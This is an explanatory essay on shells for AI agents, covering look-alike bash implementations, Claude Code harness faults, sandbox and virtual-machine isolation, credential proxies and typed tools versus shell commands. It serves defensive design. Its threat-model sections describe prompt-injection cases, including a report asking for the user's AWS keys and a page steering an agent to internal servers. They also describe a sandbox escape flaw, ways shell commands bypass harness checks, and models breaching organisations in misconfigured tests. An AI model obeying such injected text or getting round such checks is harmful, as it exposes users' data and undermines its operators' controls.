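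On Windows, the model may not get a Unix shell. Claude Code uses PowerShell when Bash is absent, according to Anthropic's *Week 18 · April 27* (2026). PowerShell has its own look-alikes of Unix commands, such as `ls`, which is another name for a PowerShell command. The common Unix form `ls -la` fails because that command has no `-la` option.

A user's settings can also change what a command does. An alias can replace one command with another, and the locale, which sets the language and character rules, can affect sorting and pattern matching. On 30 October 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code's Bash tool to remove any `which` alias inherited from the user, so that the model gets the standard command for locating programs.

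In the same release, Anthropic made most `git grep` commands on macOS use the plain C locale to avoid a reported memory leak. Programs in that locale generally treat each byte as a character, so even though `git grep` is a real program, a search for `caf.` may handle "café" differently than it would in the user's own terminal.

### Faults in Claude Code's own commands

Shipping the utilities with the harness removes some of this variation. Because Claude Code includes `bfs` and `ugrep`, the model normally gets the same search programs on macOS and Linux, whatever the user has installed.

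However, the embedded programs introduced new faults. According to changelogs-info's *claude code* (2026), a copy of the product's release notes, the embedded `grep`, `find` and `rg` commands failed if the running Claude Code program disappeared from the disk. Since late April 2026, Claude Code has used the installed programs in that case. Searches keep working, but on a Mac `grep` may change from ugrep to the BSD version mid-session.

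The same release reduced the number of files that `find` holds open at once in large folder trees. Operating systems limit this number, and a search that reaches the limit may fail or skip folders. It's unclear from the release notes whether users had run into this.

A harness can also break commands that use real programs. Claude Code's Bash tool used to alter exclamation marks in some piped commands, as Anthropic noted when it fixed the bug. This broke filters such as `jq 'select(.x != .y)'`, which selects records whose `x` and `y` values differ, even though bash and `jq` were working correctly.

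Another fault, which produced no error message, involved the file of settings that users can have Claude Code load before each command. Until Anthropic fixed the fault in April 2026, the Bash tool returned no output if the last line of that file was a comment. Presumably the harness had joined the file and the model's command so that the command became part of the comment. Empty output from a `grep` search would normally mean that there were no matches.

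### Comparing an imitation with real bash

Bashkit's developers look for differences by running randomly generated scripts in both their shell and real bash and comparing the output. Random scripts can reveal faults that no developer thought to test for, but they rarely resemble what a model would write.

Other projects use existing test collections. rust-bash runs the Oils tests and keeps a list of the ones it expects to fail. According to gbash's *Compatibility*, gbash runs the test suite for GNU's basic utilities and the Oils tests, comparing its Oils results with those of a fixed version of bash. If the version weren't fixed, a new release of bash could change the expected results.

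gbash also publishes a pass rate. gbash's *POSIX Shell* (2026) lists 201 features of the shell language in POSIX, the standard for Unix-like systems, along with some bash extensions. The developers exclude nine features that don't fit the sandbox and count 179 of the remaining 192 as passing, or 93.23%. The counts don't quite add up, because the page also lists 16 partly supported features, although only 13 of the 192 remain. The developers made the assessment themselves, from test results and a review of the code.

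A high score of this kind would not rule out the `grep` fault. The list covers the shell's own language, such as quoting, loops and pipes, but not pattern matching inside `grep`. A test based strictly on POSIX could also miss the fault, because `\|` is a GNU extension.

Pass rates also depend on what counts as a pass. Linux Standard Base's *LSB Standard Shell Proposal* (2001) reports that real bash, in version 2.04, failed 55 of 492 tests of POSIX conformance. Of the 437 tests recorded as passes, only 333 were actual successes. The suite had classified the other 104 as unsupported, not implemented or untested. (The figures are far too old to describe bash today.)

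Bashkit's developers can mark a test as a known difference from bash, the shell it imitates, which removes the test from the comparison. Version 0.7.0 also skipped another 32 tests entirely. These exclusions help the developers notice new faults, but they also mean that a perfect result doesn't show that the two shells behave identically.

An agent's shell is best tested with commands that models actually write, because a shell could support hundreds of rare features and still fail often if it lacked a few common ones. Bashkit's developers analysed models' attempts at tasks and found several common features that their shell didn't support. These included `chmod +x`, which makes a file executable, and `&` in a `sed` replacement, which inserts the matched text. The developers have since added both.

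### How well do models cope?

Bashkit's developers also measured how well models work in the imitation. In June 2026 they gave five models 58 tasks, with these results:

| Model | Tasks passed | Successful tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55 | 96% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 94% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 54 | 85% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51 | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49 | 93% |

GPT-5.3-Codex passed 54 tasks although 15% of its calls failed, so it probably recovered from many of the errors. Sonnet 4.6 had fewer failed calls but passed five fewer tasks. A call can succeed without helping with the task. If the imitation behaves differently from the original but reports no error, the call may well count as a success.

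The developers published no results for the same tasks in real bash, so it isn't clear how many failures came from the imitation. All five models failed the same two tasks, possibly because the imitation or the tests had a fault, or because the tasks were hard. Running those two tasks in real bash would help to identify the cause.

Other evidence suggests that clear errors help. Chattopadhyay and colleagues found that, for one model, specific error messages raised accuracy far more than a second attempt alone. They tested typed calls rather than shell commands, but an error that names an unsupported flag gives the model the same kind of help.

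### Why loud errors aren't always enough

Strands Agents' rule of rejecting every unsupported flag sometimes makes the model make an unnecessary extra call. In most tasks it doesn't matter whether `cp -p` keeps a file's timestamps, so ignoring the flag would do no harm. The rule is still the safer default, because the shell can't detect when the timestamps matter.

A pipe can also hide an error. Suppose a model looks for the latest version number with this command:

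```bash
sort -V versions.txt | tail -n 1
```

Strands Shell's `sort` doesn't support `-V`, the option for sorting version numbers, so it fails and passes nothing to `tail`. `tail` succeeds with no input, and since a pipeline normally returns the exit code of its last command, the pipeline returns 0, which indicates success. In real bash, a script can use `set -o pipefail` to make the pipeline report the failure, but Strands Shell rejects that option too. The error message from `sort` may still reach the model, unless the command includes `2>/dev/null`, a common way to discard error messages.

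Documentation helps only if it reaches the model and is correct. Strands Agents' list is more than a thousand words long, and putting all of it in the prompt would add to the cost of every request. A short instruction to use `grep -E` for alternatives would cost much less, but the developer has to know which differences matter. Documentation can also fall behind the code. On Bashkit's page for version 0.8.0, one table says `chmod` accepts only numeric modes, while another part of the page lists `chmod +x` as implemented.

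Limits on output and running time protect the harness from runaway commands, but they also make the imitation behave differently from the original. By default, just-bash stops a loop after 10,000 iterations, and the error message identifies the limit. This is better than cutting a result short without warning, because a model that sees only the first 100 matches of a search may report that there are exactly 100.

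According to Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.191* (2026), Anthropic changed Claude Code's typed Grep tool in June 2026 so that its result includes the total number of matches and whether that count is complete. Plain text from a shell `grep` has no such fields, so the harness has to add a visible notice when it cuts the output.

If an imitation can't do a job, a harness can move the work to a full machine, as Vercel Labs suggests for just-bash. This works well when a program is missing, because the error shows that the agent needs the machine. But when the imitation's `grep` wrongly returns no matches, there is no error to trigger the move. A developer could rerun a sample of read-only commands on a real machine and compare the results, though this would use some of the time and money that the imitation was meant to save.

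Moving to a real machine can also introduce errors. An agent in Strands Shell might discover that `grep 'error|warning'` matches either word without `-E`, then save that command in a script. On a machine with GNU grep, the same script would search for the literal text `error|warning` and find nothing.

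## What does each design protect against?

Developers accept some of these differences because a shell that never starts a real program is easier to confine. How much safety they gain depends on the threat. A rule that stops a careless agent from deleting the wrong folder may not stop a hostile user looking for a bug in it.

### Mistakes, injections, hostile users and flaws

A model can do damage without anyone attacking it. *Secure agent setup*, a guide from the Apache Software Foundation's Magpie project, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to set up GitHub authentication. To save the user a step, the agent reads `~/.netrc`, a file of stored passwords. The passwords are now in the model's context, and the harness resends them with every request.

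In a prompt injection, an outsider puts harmful instructions in text the agent reads. The same guide gives the example of a security report that contains a request to paste in the file with the user's AWS keys "for context". The agent has to read the report to do its job, and it may comply. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* describes a similar risk from a code repository's README file. Anthropic trains its models to resist such instructions but still recommends controls outside the model, such as a network rule that blocks an upload even if the model attempts it.

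A company that runs agents for many customers also has to consider hostile users, who may be able to dictate the exact commands an agent runs and can keep trying until something works. They might try to read another customer's data or use up the machine's memory.

The tool itself may also have a flaw. For example, a bug in the code that checks file paths may let a command reach a folder that the rules forbid, even if the developer wrote the rules carefully. A hostile user will search for such bugs, but a model could also trigger one by accident.

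The designs differ in what an agent can reach and in which component has to refuse a forbidden request:

| Design | What the agent can reach | What enforces the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Real shell without isolation | everything the user's account can reach | the operating system's ordinary permissions |
| Real shell in a sandbox or container | the folders and addresses the developer allows | the machine's operating-system kernel, often with a network proxy |
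| Real shell in a virtual machine | the virtual machine's own disk and whatever the developer shares with it | the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines |
| Look-alike utilities | the files and addresses the developer supplies | the interpreter, usually in the same process as the harness |
| Typed tools | whatever the functions can do | the functions' own code |
| Programmatic tool calling | whatever the functions can do | the functions' code and the environment that runs the program |

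### A command inherits the rights of its process

When bash starts `cat`, the new process normally runs under the same user account as the harness. The operating system checks whether that account may read the file, but it can't distinguish a person's command from a model's. If a developer starts an agent on her laptop, its commands can read her private keys, delete another client's project and connect to her company's internal servers, because she can do these things herself.

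A new process also inherits environment variables. Many developers keep keys for GitHub or AWS in a file that their shell loads at startup, so the harness receives the keys and passes them on to the commands it runs. Apache Magpie's guide points out that a program the agent starts can read the keys even if the agent never reads them directly. A user who reviews the agent's commands might see nothing suspicious.

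### User approval and rules on commands

A harness can ask the user before it runs a command. This protects well against mistakes if the user reads and understands each command, but an agent may ask dozens of times an hour. According to Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026), many agents now run in what AWS calls "YOLO mode", where every action runs without human review. Docker, which sells sandboxes for running agents this way, argues that guardrails matter only when something outside the agent enforces them.

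Permission rules can replace some requests for the user's approval. In Claude Code, a rule determines whether a tool call runs, fails or waits for approval. Approving commands by name offers weak protection, because a permitted program may do much more than its name suggests.

In its default permission mode, Claude Code also requires approval for any `rm` or `rmdir` command that it recognises as removing the working folder or another critical path, even if a rule allows the command. Anthropic calls this a permission gate, not a sandbox, and refers developers to filesystem controls for real limits on writing. The gate works only if Claude Code recognises the command from its text. If the folder is read-only, the operating system refuses the deletion, whichever program attempts it.

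### Isolation by the operating system

Anthropic's open-source sandbox-runtime uses the operating system to restrict which paths a process can read and write, through bubblewrap on Linux and `sandbox-exec` on macOS. The limits also cover programs that the shell starts. Network traffic goes through a proxy that forwards requests only to approved domains. A connection to an outside host fails if it skips the proxy.

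This kind of sandbox takes little work to set up and barely slows commands, but it has two weaknesses. The sandboxed processes share the kernel, the core of the operating system, with everything else on the machine, so a flaw in the kernel could let a process escape the sandbox. The proxy also accepts the host name that the client supplies without decrypting the traffic to check it, so code in the sandbox may be able to reach hosts that aren't on the allowed list. A proxy that decrypts traffic can check more, but the developer has to install its certificate in the sandbox.

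A container gives its processes their own view of the files, the network and other running processes, but it shares the host's kernel. Anthropic says the strength of this isolation depends on the setup. Anthropic's hardened example turns off the network, makes the container's own filesystem read-only, runs commands as an ordinary user and limits the container to 2 GB of memory and 100 processes. A developer could undo much of this protection by giving the container access to a home folder that contains keys. Even read-only access to a project can expose passwords, which developers often keep in a file named `.env`.

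gVisor, an additional layer for containers, handles most system calls itself so that few of them reach the real kernel. An attacker would have to break gVisor first. Anthropic says calculations run at about full speed with gVisor and simple system calls take about twice as long, while programs that constantly open and close files can be 10 to 200 times slower. A recursive `grep` over thousands of small files may be close to the worst case.

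A virtual machine has its own kernel, so a flaw in that kernel doesn't directly endanger the host. Firecracker, a program for running small virtual machines, can start one in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 MiB of memory overhead. Anthropic cautions that a virtual machine isn't automatically safer than gVisor, because its security depends on the hypervisor and on the code that simulates devices such as disks.

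Several vendors now offer a real shell in a virtual machine. Docker's *Sandboxes* run a complete agent, such as Claude Code or Codex, in a small virtual machine. Cloudflare's *Sandbox* runs only the agent's commands in the virtual machine, which can't read the agent's storage or environment variables and has no internet access unless the developer allows it. The `Sandbox` feature in Strands Agents uses the same arrangement. The agent process stays on the developer's machine and makes the model calls there.

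If the agent stays outside the virtual machine, a harmful command running inside can't easily read the conversation or the model's API key. However, the agent's other tools also run outside, where the virtual machine doesn't limit them. Putting the whole agent inside confines all of its local tools, but the developer then has to find another way to keep valuable keys out of the machine.

### Deny by default

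A real shell starts with all the user's rights and the developer takes some away, while a look-alike shell can start with none. According to Strands Agents' *Strands Shell Security Model*, a new Strands Shell has no files, network access or credentials until the developer adds them. If the developer forgets to add a folder, the agent's task fails and someone notices, whereas everything may appear to work when the developer of a real shell forgets to block one.

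According to the security page, a new shell has no network access, but Strands Agents wrote in the launch announcement that the shell allows public web addresses by default and blocks only private ones. A developer who wants no network access should therefore test the installed version.

By default, the agent gets a copy of each folder if the developer sets up the shell with a configuration file, but it gets the live files if the developer uses the Python or Node.js interface. An agent with live files may destroy real work by deleting the wrong folder, so Strands Agents recommends always stating in code which mode to use, copy or live. It also recommends sharing only the folder an agent needs, such as `/my/project/src`, since the project folder above it may contain passwords.

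Strands Shell blocks access to private networks because an attacker could use the agent to reach them. For example, a web page might contain a hidden instruction to fetch data from a server inside a company's network. The agent's machine may be able to reach that server even though the page's author can't. On many cloud machines, programs can also get temporary credentials from a metadata service at an internal address.

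Besides private networks, the shell's guard on internal addresses blocks the metadata service and the machine's own local address, including several IPv6 forms of these addresses. It checks the numerical address as well as the name because a name that looks public can point to a private address. A developer can accidentally disable the guard by allowing every address that begins with `https://`, so the list of allowed addresses should name specific sites.

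### Using a key without seeing it

An agent that works with GitHub or a payment service needs a credential, such as a secret key. If the key is in an environment variable, any command can print it. Anthropic recommends keeping the key in a proxy outside the sandbox:

1. The agent sends its request without a key.
2. The proxy checks whether the address is on the approved list.
3. The proxy adds the key and forwards the request.

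Encryption complicates the third step, because the proxy can't insert anything into an ordinary HTTPS connection without decrypting the traffic. Alternatively, the developer can provide a typed tool that calls a service outside the sandbox to make the request. For example, an MCP server could accept Git commands from the agent and forward them to a service on the host, which adds the password.

Strands Shell also adds keys without showing them to the agent, but does so within its own process. The developer links each key to the beginning of a web address. The match ends at a path boundary, so a key for `/orders` shouldn't go to `/orders-old`. According to Strands Agents, the key stays out of error messages and Lua scripts.

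A server can answer a request with a redirect, which sends the client to another address. If the client sent the key there too, an attacker might be able to use a redirect to steal it. Strands Shell never adds the key again after a redirect, even to the same site. *just-bash* checks its rules again and adds the key only if one covers the new address. Strands Shell's stricter method could break requests to services that use redirects legitimately.

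Sandboxes that run real programs can keep credentials hidden, as look-alike shells can. Cloudflare's *Agents have their own computers with Sandboxes GA* describes adding the credentials at the network layer.

An external proxy also helps protect the key from an attacker who takes over the process that runs the commands. Strands Shell alone keeps the key in that process's memory, where commands can't read it but the attacker might be able to. With an external proxy, the attacker would also have to break into the proxy.

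### What Strands Shell doesn't cover

Strands Agents describes Strands Shell as a mediation layer, not a hardened sandbox. The shell checks the agent's requests, but it runs in the same process as the developer's code, so no second barrier contains the damage if a script breaks the engine.

The time and output limits in Strands Agents' shell are meant to stop runaway commands. With a configuration file, the default time limit is 30 seconds per command. Strands Agents doesn't claim that these limits will stop someone who deliberately tries to exhaust the processor or memory, and recommends operating-system limits for that. Nor does it claim to protect against attacks that infer secrets from timing, or flaws in the engine that let a script corrupt the process's memory. Agents that don't trust each other shouldn't share a shell.

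Strands Agents recommends running each shell in its own container or virtual machine to protect against hostile customers. It describes the shell alone as sufficient for a coding agent working on a repository or a research agent with a limited API key.

Prompt injection makes this distinction less clear. A research agent may work for a trusted user but read pages written by strangers, and one of those pages could cause the model to run an attacker's commands. The attacker has less control than a hostile customer, because the model may refuse or change the commands. Still, a developer whose agent handles both sensitive data and untrusted pages has good reason to add the second barrier.

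### How just-bash, gbash and Bashkit differ

All three shells are designed to run scripts that may be hostile. By default, each shell uses files in memory and has no network access, but their developers describe different weaknesses.

just-bash relies mainly on giving a bash script no intended way to become JavaScript code or start a process. A second layer blocks dangerous JavaScript features while a script runs. The developers say that an attacker who could already run JavaScript might get around this layer, so they treat it as a backup. In their threat model, they rate the remaining risk from the optional Python interpreter as medium and all other remaining risks as low.

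They also trust the filesystem, network functions and custom commands that the harness's developer supplies. If the shop from the earlier example added an `order` command that returned any customer's order, just-bash would run it as written, because it protects the harness from scripts, not from mistakes in the harness's own code.

gbash is an earlier-stage product. gbash's *Security Model* promises that the shell can see only what the developer provides, but gbash's own developers label it alpha software and recommend containers or virtual machines for production work with sensitive data. They warn that a filesystem layered over real folders may not fully resolve symbolic links, which could let a script read files outside the permitted area. Blocking private network addresses is optional in gbash. A record of the agent's commands may also contain passwords, and although gbash can remove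 common kinds of secrets, it offers an unfiltered version too.

Bashkit has the most detailed threat model. It lists each threat with a number and a status, such as mitigated, partial, accepted or the caller's risk. For example, `sleep` can ignore the overall time limit, a threat listed as only partly mitigated. The caller is responsible for keeping secrets out of the environment variables.

Some of the labels are doubtful. The developers list several kinds of invisible characters in file names as mitigated, but describe the protection as "planned" for some and the characters as "not detected" for others. Anyone comparing shells would need to read the explanations as well as count the labels.

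Bashkit and Strands Shell also come with different advice for separating customers who don't trust each other. Bashkit's developers say that giving each customer a separate shell instance isolates them fully, partly because Bashkit is written in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. Strands Shell is also written in Rust, but Strands Agents recommends a container or virtual machine for each hostile customer. That advice is more cautious, and no independent comparison shows that Bashkit is safe without the extra barrier.

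Bashkit's developers have written 117 tests based on their threat model and another 53 for network security. They also probed their SQLite command and found two gaps, one of which let some databases grow past the configured limit. They fixed both, but the size limit gap shows how easily a rule can cover one route to a resource and miss another.

### A flaw between the sandbox and its host

Even a strong isolation engine needs code that passes data in and out. *Heaps of Built-ins* (Haynes, 2026) describes an August 2026 case involving a flaw in isolated-vm, a library for running untrusted JavaScript. Haynes writes for Endor Labs, the security company that found the flaw.

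isolated-vm uses a feature of V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome and Node.js, called an isolate. Each isolate has its own memory and its own copies of JavaScript's standard objects, so a script in one can't follow a reference to an object in another. An older library, vm2, let both sides share memory, and people documented more than twenty escapes before its maintainers deprecated it.

Because of this separation, isolated-vm must copy data between the script and the host program. Endor Labs found a critical flaw in the C++ code that does this. A script could exploit the flaw to crash the host program and potentially take control of it, even though V8 still kept the two memories separate. The maintainer fixed the flaw in versions 7.0.1 and 6.2.0.

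isolated-vm has more than a million downloads a week. One user is Mastra, an agent framework that runs model-written programs combining several tools. In a design like this, the security of programmatic tool calling depends on the copying code and the tools as well as on the isolate. Look-alike shells have similar connections wherever a command requests a real file, a web page or a function from the harness. Haynes advises developers to review everything they expose to a script, because in this case a single exposed reference was enough to reach the faulty code.

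### Misuse of permitted access

Suppose a support agent is allowed to read customer records and post replies to a public forum. A customer's message contains a hidden instruction to include another customer's address in the reply. If the agent follows it, a virtual machine or a look-alike shell would let the agent read the record and post the address, because the developer gave it access to both the file and the forum.

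No design can prevent all misuse of this kind while leaving the agent able to do its job. Strands Agents says that an agent reading a folder the developer has shared is intended behavior. Anthropic warns that an agent can send data to any domain its proxy allows. Hiding a key from the agent doesn't prevent misuse either, since the agent can still use the key for anything the service permits.

Developers can limit the damage by granting less access or by adding rules about combinations of actions. Strands Box, which AWS released in October 2026 as a developer preview for Macs with Apple chips, uses such rules. It runs the agent in an operating-system sandbox, passes the agent's shell commands and Python code through its own interpreters, and checks actions against policies written in Dogwood, a language AWS released in August. These policies can refer to what the agent has already done.

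A policy can block outgoing web requests after the agent has read a folder of customer data, whether it used a shell command or a Python script. Another can allow `git push` only after the tests pass. In a demonstration that Help Net Security describes, a policy lets an agent post to Slack three times in ten minutes. The fourth attempt fails with a message naming the rule, which gives the agent a reason to wait.

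These rules also have gaps. If the developer gives the agent access to a folder directly in the sandbox's configuration, the policy engine neither checks the agent's reads of that folder nor records them in its history. A rule about customer data would then never take effect. A limit of $100 a day on payments still allows a fraudulent payment of $99. Marc Brooker, who described the design for AWS, also acknowledges that Strands Box relies on more code that must be trusted, including complex interpreters, and that a bug in that code could let an action bypass the policy.

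GitHub's Agentic Workflows limit misuse by delaying an agent's actions. A component called SafeOutputs holds the agent's proposed changes, such as pull requests, until it has finished. GitHub can then run fixed checks on the changes, including a limit on their number, before any take effect. This suits work that can wait until the end of a session, but an agent that needs the result of one change before making the next would have difficulty.

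### Mediation inside a virtual machine

A look-alike shell and a virtual machine protect against different failures, so Strands Agents recommends combining them for hostile workloads. For example, a virtual machine could contain one customer's project and connect only to `api.example.com`. Inside it, Strands Shell could give the agent a copy of the source folder and allow requests only to the site's `/orders` section. A basic virtual machine with a list of approved domains couldn't restrict requests to one section of a site.

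If an attacker breaks the shell, the virtual machine still protects the host and other customers and limits how much memory the attacker can use. But the attacker might reach the rest of this customer's project and other parts of the permitted site. Any keys inside the shell would also be at risk, which is a reason to keep the most valuable ones in an external proxy.

The combination starts more slowly than the look-alike shell alone, because the virtual machine has to start first. The look-alike shell still can't run compilers or other real programs. An agent that needs those must use the virtual machine's real shell, and any detailed rules then have to apply elsewhere, such as at the network proxy.

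In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security tests, so developers have to check that their isolation works. They can test it from inside the finished environment by trying to read a dummy password file outside the project and to contact a test server that isn't on the approved list. Both attempts should fail, and developers should repeat them whenever they change the configuration.

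## When are typed tools still the better choice?

A network rule can stop an agent from contacting an unapproved server, but it can't allow a $40 refund and block a $4,000 one, because both requests go to the same server. To treat them differently, the harness has to recognise the request as a refund and find the amount. A typed tool supplies both in named fields before any money moves, whereas with a shell command the harness has to work them out from the text.

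### A refund as a function and as a command

Suppose a shop's support agent can refund orders. With a typed tool, the model emits this call:

```json
{"name": "refund",
 "arguments": {"order_id": "1234", "amount": 40.00}}
```

With a shell, it could send the request to the payment service itself:

```bash
curl https://payments.example.com/v1/refunds \
  -H "Authorization: Bearer $PAYMENT_KEY" \
  -d order=1234 -d amount=4000
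```

This imaginary service counts in cents, so a model that writes `amount=40` refunds 40 cents. The developer of `refund` can write the conversion to cents once, so the model never has to do it.

Before paying, the harness and the code behind `refund` can go through a fixed series of steps:

1. Check that `order_id` is text and `amount` is a number.
2. Check that the order belongs to the customer in this conversation.
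3. Check that the amount is positive and no more than the customer paid, minus earlier refunds.
4. Check that the agent has already looked up this order with `get_order`.
5. Ask an employee to approve any refund above $100.
6. Send the payment and record the order, the amount and the employee's name.

The schema covers only step 1. The rest is ordinary code with access to the shop's records. Some of these checks are also possible with the shell command, but they're harder to make reliable:

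| Check | `refund(order_id, amount)` | `curl` in a shell |
|---|---|---|
| Valid arguments | the harness checks them before the call | the payment service checks them on arrival |
| Right customer | the function compares the order with the conversation | the payment service usually can't, because it has no access to the conversation |
| Amount within the limit | the function checks the shop's records | the payment service may enforce its own limit |
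| Approval above $100 | the harness compares one number | the harness has to find the amount in the text, or ask about every command |
| `get_order` first | the harness looks for an earlier call by name | the harness has to recognise both commands |
| Log | separate fields for order, amount and approver | the text of the command |

A harness that searches each command for `/v1/refunds` and reads the number after `amount=` can miss the amount of a refund. The model might write `amount=$(cat total.txt)`, which takes the number from a file, or send the same request from a Python script. The log would then lack the amount too, so the shop couldn't use it to add up yesterday's refunds.

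The typed call also makes human approval more useful. An employee can quickly answer a question such as "Refund $40.00 for order 1234?", while approving the `curl` command requires someone who can read it and remembers that the service takes amounts in cents.

A developer could get the same protection without JSON by adding a custom command to an imitation shell, so that the model writes `refund 1234 40.00`, and putting the same checks behind it. The command must take known arguments and be the agent's only way to issue refunds. If the agent has a shell that can use the payment key, it can skip every check in `refund`.

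### Reading a file before editing it

Claude Code's typed Edit tool replaces text in a file, and the harness can refuse the edit if the model hasn't viewed the file first. Without this check, a model might assume that `client.py` sets the timeout to 30 seconds, because many similar programs do, and plan its change around a value that isn't there.

Typed tools make it easy to enforce the rule that a model must read a file before editing it. Read and Edit both take the file's path as an argument, so the harness can keep a list of the files the model has read and check it before each edit.

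After searches moved into the shell, a model could find the right line with `grep` but still had to call Read before editing it. Anthropic removed this extra step in June by letting a single-file `grep`, `egrep` or `fgrep` count as reading. The guarantee that a model has read a file before editing it started with a typed tool, but now partly depends on the harness interpreting a shell command correctly. For example, `grep timeout client.py` displays text from the file, but `grep timeout client.py | wc -l` displays only a number, which is presumably why a command with a pipe doesn't count.

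The guarantee is also weaker than before. `grep` may print one line of a 500-line file, so the model could change `timeout = 30` without seeing a comment above it explaining why the value must stay at 30. Still, the model has seen the line's current text, which is probably enough for most small edits.

A rule attached to the Edit tool doesn't cover every way to change a file. For example, `sed -i 's/30/60/' client.py` edits the file through the shell without calling Edit. The harness could also check for `sed -i`, but that wouldn't catch a Python script, which can write to a file in many ways.

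The same problem affects another safeguard from June. Claude Code now asks the user before it writes to files that can cause code to run, such as `.zshenv`, which a shell loads when it starts, or `.npmrc`, which configures a JavaScript package manager. It asks even in the mode that otherwise accepts edits automatically. The harness can compare the file name in a typed call with a list, but a shell command might build the name from variables or copy a whole folder over the file. Operating system permissions protect against those commands more dependably.

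Schmid argues that a harness around a shell can provide most of the protections of typed tools. His example of the four-file rename also shows that a model can write its own checks before an edit. But the model can leave those checks out, while a check in the harness runs every time. A skipped check may not matter much for a rename in a project under version control, because the user can undo a mistake, but it may matter more for a refund, which a shop can't easily take back.

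### Which errors does a schema prevent?

Validation checks a call's form, so a call can pass and still be wrong. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) gives the example of a tool for creating support tickets. Its schema requires `due_date` to be text, so "2024-11-06" and "Nov 6, 2024" are both valid, although the ticket system may accept only one. The schema also can't express when a ticket needs a contact person or how its priority relates to the deadline for a reply. In Anthropic's internal tests, adding sample calls to tool descriptions raised accuracy on calls with complicated arguments from 72% to 90%, but Anthropic doesn't give the number of tasks.

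In *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents* (March 2026), Sigdel and Baral tried to measure which errors schemas prevent. They described the same tools in three ways: in prose, as JSON Schemas, and as JSON Schemas with detailed error messages about the faulty fields. They generated the prose and the schemas from the same source so that both contained the same information. The agent had to diagnose software faults by searching logs, reading measurements, correcting settings and repairing code.

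They tested one very small model, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, on eight tasks. The model attempted each task with limits of 3, 5, 8 and 12 steps, and three times with each limit. After excluding 12 runs that timed out, Sigdel and Baral had 276 runs, with these averages per run:

| | Prose | Schema | Schema and detailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls with an invalid form | 5.39 | 3.72 | 3.72 |
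| Valid calls that failed when run | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Valid calls that didn't help with the task | 0.93 | 3.03 | 3.03 |
| Tasks solved | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The schemas reduced invalid calls by 31%, but unhelpful calls more than tripled. Part of this increase may come from how the study classifies calls. A call counts as unhelpful only if its form is valid, so correcting the form of a pointless call moves it from invalid to unhelpful. Invalid and unhelpful calls together rose slightly, from 6.32 to 6.75 per run. The step limits average seven, so the model wasted nearly all its steps with either description.

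The detailed errors had no measurable effect here, probably because the model was too weak to use them. Similar messages helped the much larger model that Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested. The smaller model also solved no tasks, so the study can't show whether schemas help an agent finish its work, and it provides little evidence about current commercial models. It does illustrate a limit that applies to any model, which is that a schema can reject a refund without an order number but not a correctly written refund for a customer who wanted an exchange.

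### Calling typed tools from a program

A typed tool normally returns its result to the model, even if the model only has to pass it on. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* describes an agent that copies the transcript of a two-hour meeting from Google Drive to a customer record in Salesforce. The model reads the transcript in the first tool's result and writes it out again in the second tool's arguments, which could add 50,000 tokens and lead to copying errors.

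Programmatic tool calling avoids this while keeping the fixed set of functions. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* describes the following steps:

1. The developer marks the tools that programs may call, and the model can then use them as Python functions.
2. The model writes a program that calls the functions and processes their results.
3. The program runs in a container. When it reaches one of the functions, it pauses, and the harness receives a tool call with a name, arguments and a label that identifies the program.
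4. The harness carries out the call and returns the result to the program, which continues. The result doesn't enter the model's context.
5. When the program ends, the model receives only its output.

Suppose an agent has the numbers of 50 customers and must find those whose payments are more than 30 days late. It could write this:

```python
late = []
for customer_id in ids:
    record = json.loads(await get_customer({"id": customer_id}))
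    if record["days_late"] > 30:
        late.append(record["name"])
print(late)
```

The next table illustrates the saving with invented figures: 60 tokens for each direct call, 400 for each customer record, 150 for the program and 50 for the printed list. The last column gives the total tokens from calls and results that the model processes as input over all requests.

| Method | Model replies | Calls and results in context at the end | Total processed as input |
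|---|---|---|---|
| Direct calls, one per reply | 51 | 23,000 tokens | 586,500 tokens |
| Direct calls, all in one reply | 2 | 23,000 tokens | 23,000 tokens |
| One program | 2 | 200 tokens | 200 tokens |

The first total is large because each request repeats all the earlier calls and records. A model that makes all 50 calls in one reply avoids the repetition, but it still has to read every record.

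Real savings are smaller, since a task involves other text and the model needs to read some of the results. Anthropic, which sells the feature, reports these effects from its own tests:

| Test | Effect on tokens or cost | Effect on quality |
|---|---|---|
| Complex research tasks | 37% fewer tokens | not given for the same tasks |
| Project management with 75 tools | about 38% fewer billed input tokens | none |
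| Two web research benchmarks | 24% fewer input tokens | 11% better on average |
| τ²-bench, which simulates customer service | about 8% higher cost | none |

In τ²-bench, each turn needs only one or two calls in sequence. The model has to read each result before deciding on the next step, so writing a program is extra work that saves nothing. The refund agent's work is similar, and direct calls would probably suit it better.

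Anthropic has also published a much larger reduction, from 150,000 tokens to 2,000, in an example where the agent reads tool definitions from files when it needs them instead of receiving them all at the start. In *Code Mode*, Carey claims a similar benefit for Cloudflare's version, which lets an agent use an entire API through about 1,000 tokens of description. These methods save few tokens when an agent has only five short tool definitions.

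### Approval and images inside a program

The harness still receives each call by name, so the checks in `refund` also work when a program calls it in a loop. If the program tries to refund 50 orders and three of them belong to someone else, the function can reject those three. If a shell script sends the 50 requests to the payment service instead, the harness can't check each refund.

Human approval is more awkward because Anthropic's container waits only about four minutes for a result. After that, the program receives a timeout error, and the model typically tries the call again. If an employee approves a refund after five minutes and the harness pays it, the second attempt could pay it again. The developer could make `refund` reject duplicates, or leave it out of the list of tools that programs may call. Anthropic's documentation describes that list as guidance for the model, so a careful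 developer would also have the harness reject any `refund` call labelled as coming from a program.

Anthropic's strict mode makes the model's direct tool calls conform to a schema, but it doesn't work with tools that programs call. The harness or the function has to check the arguments in those calls.

Images need direct calls too. A typed tool can return a screenshot that the model sees. A program in Anthropic's container can receive only text from its tools, and a shell command also returns text. Schmid, who otherwise recommends deleting small tools, makes an exception for browser control. One typed call can click a button, wait for the page to load and return a picture of the result. With a shell, the agent has to run a command, find the saved picture and open it with a separate viewing tool.

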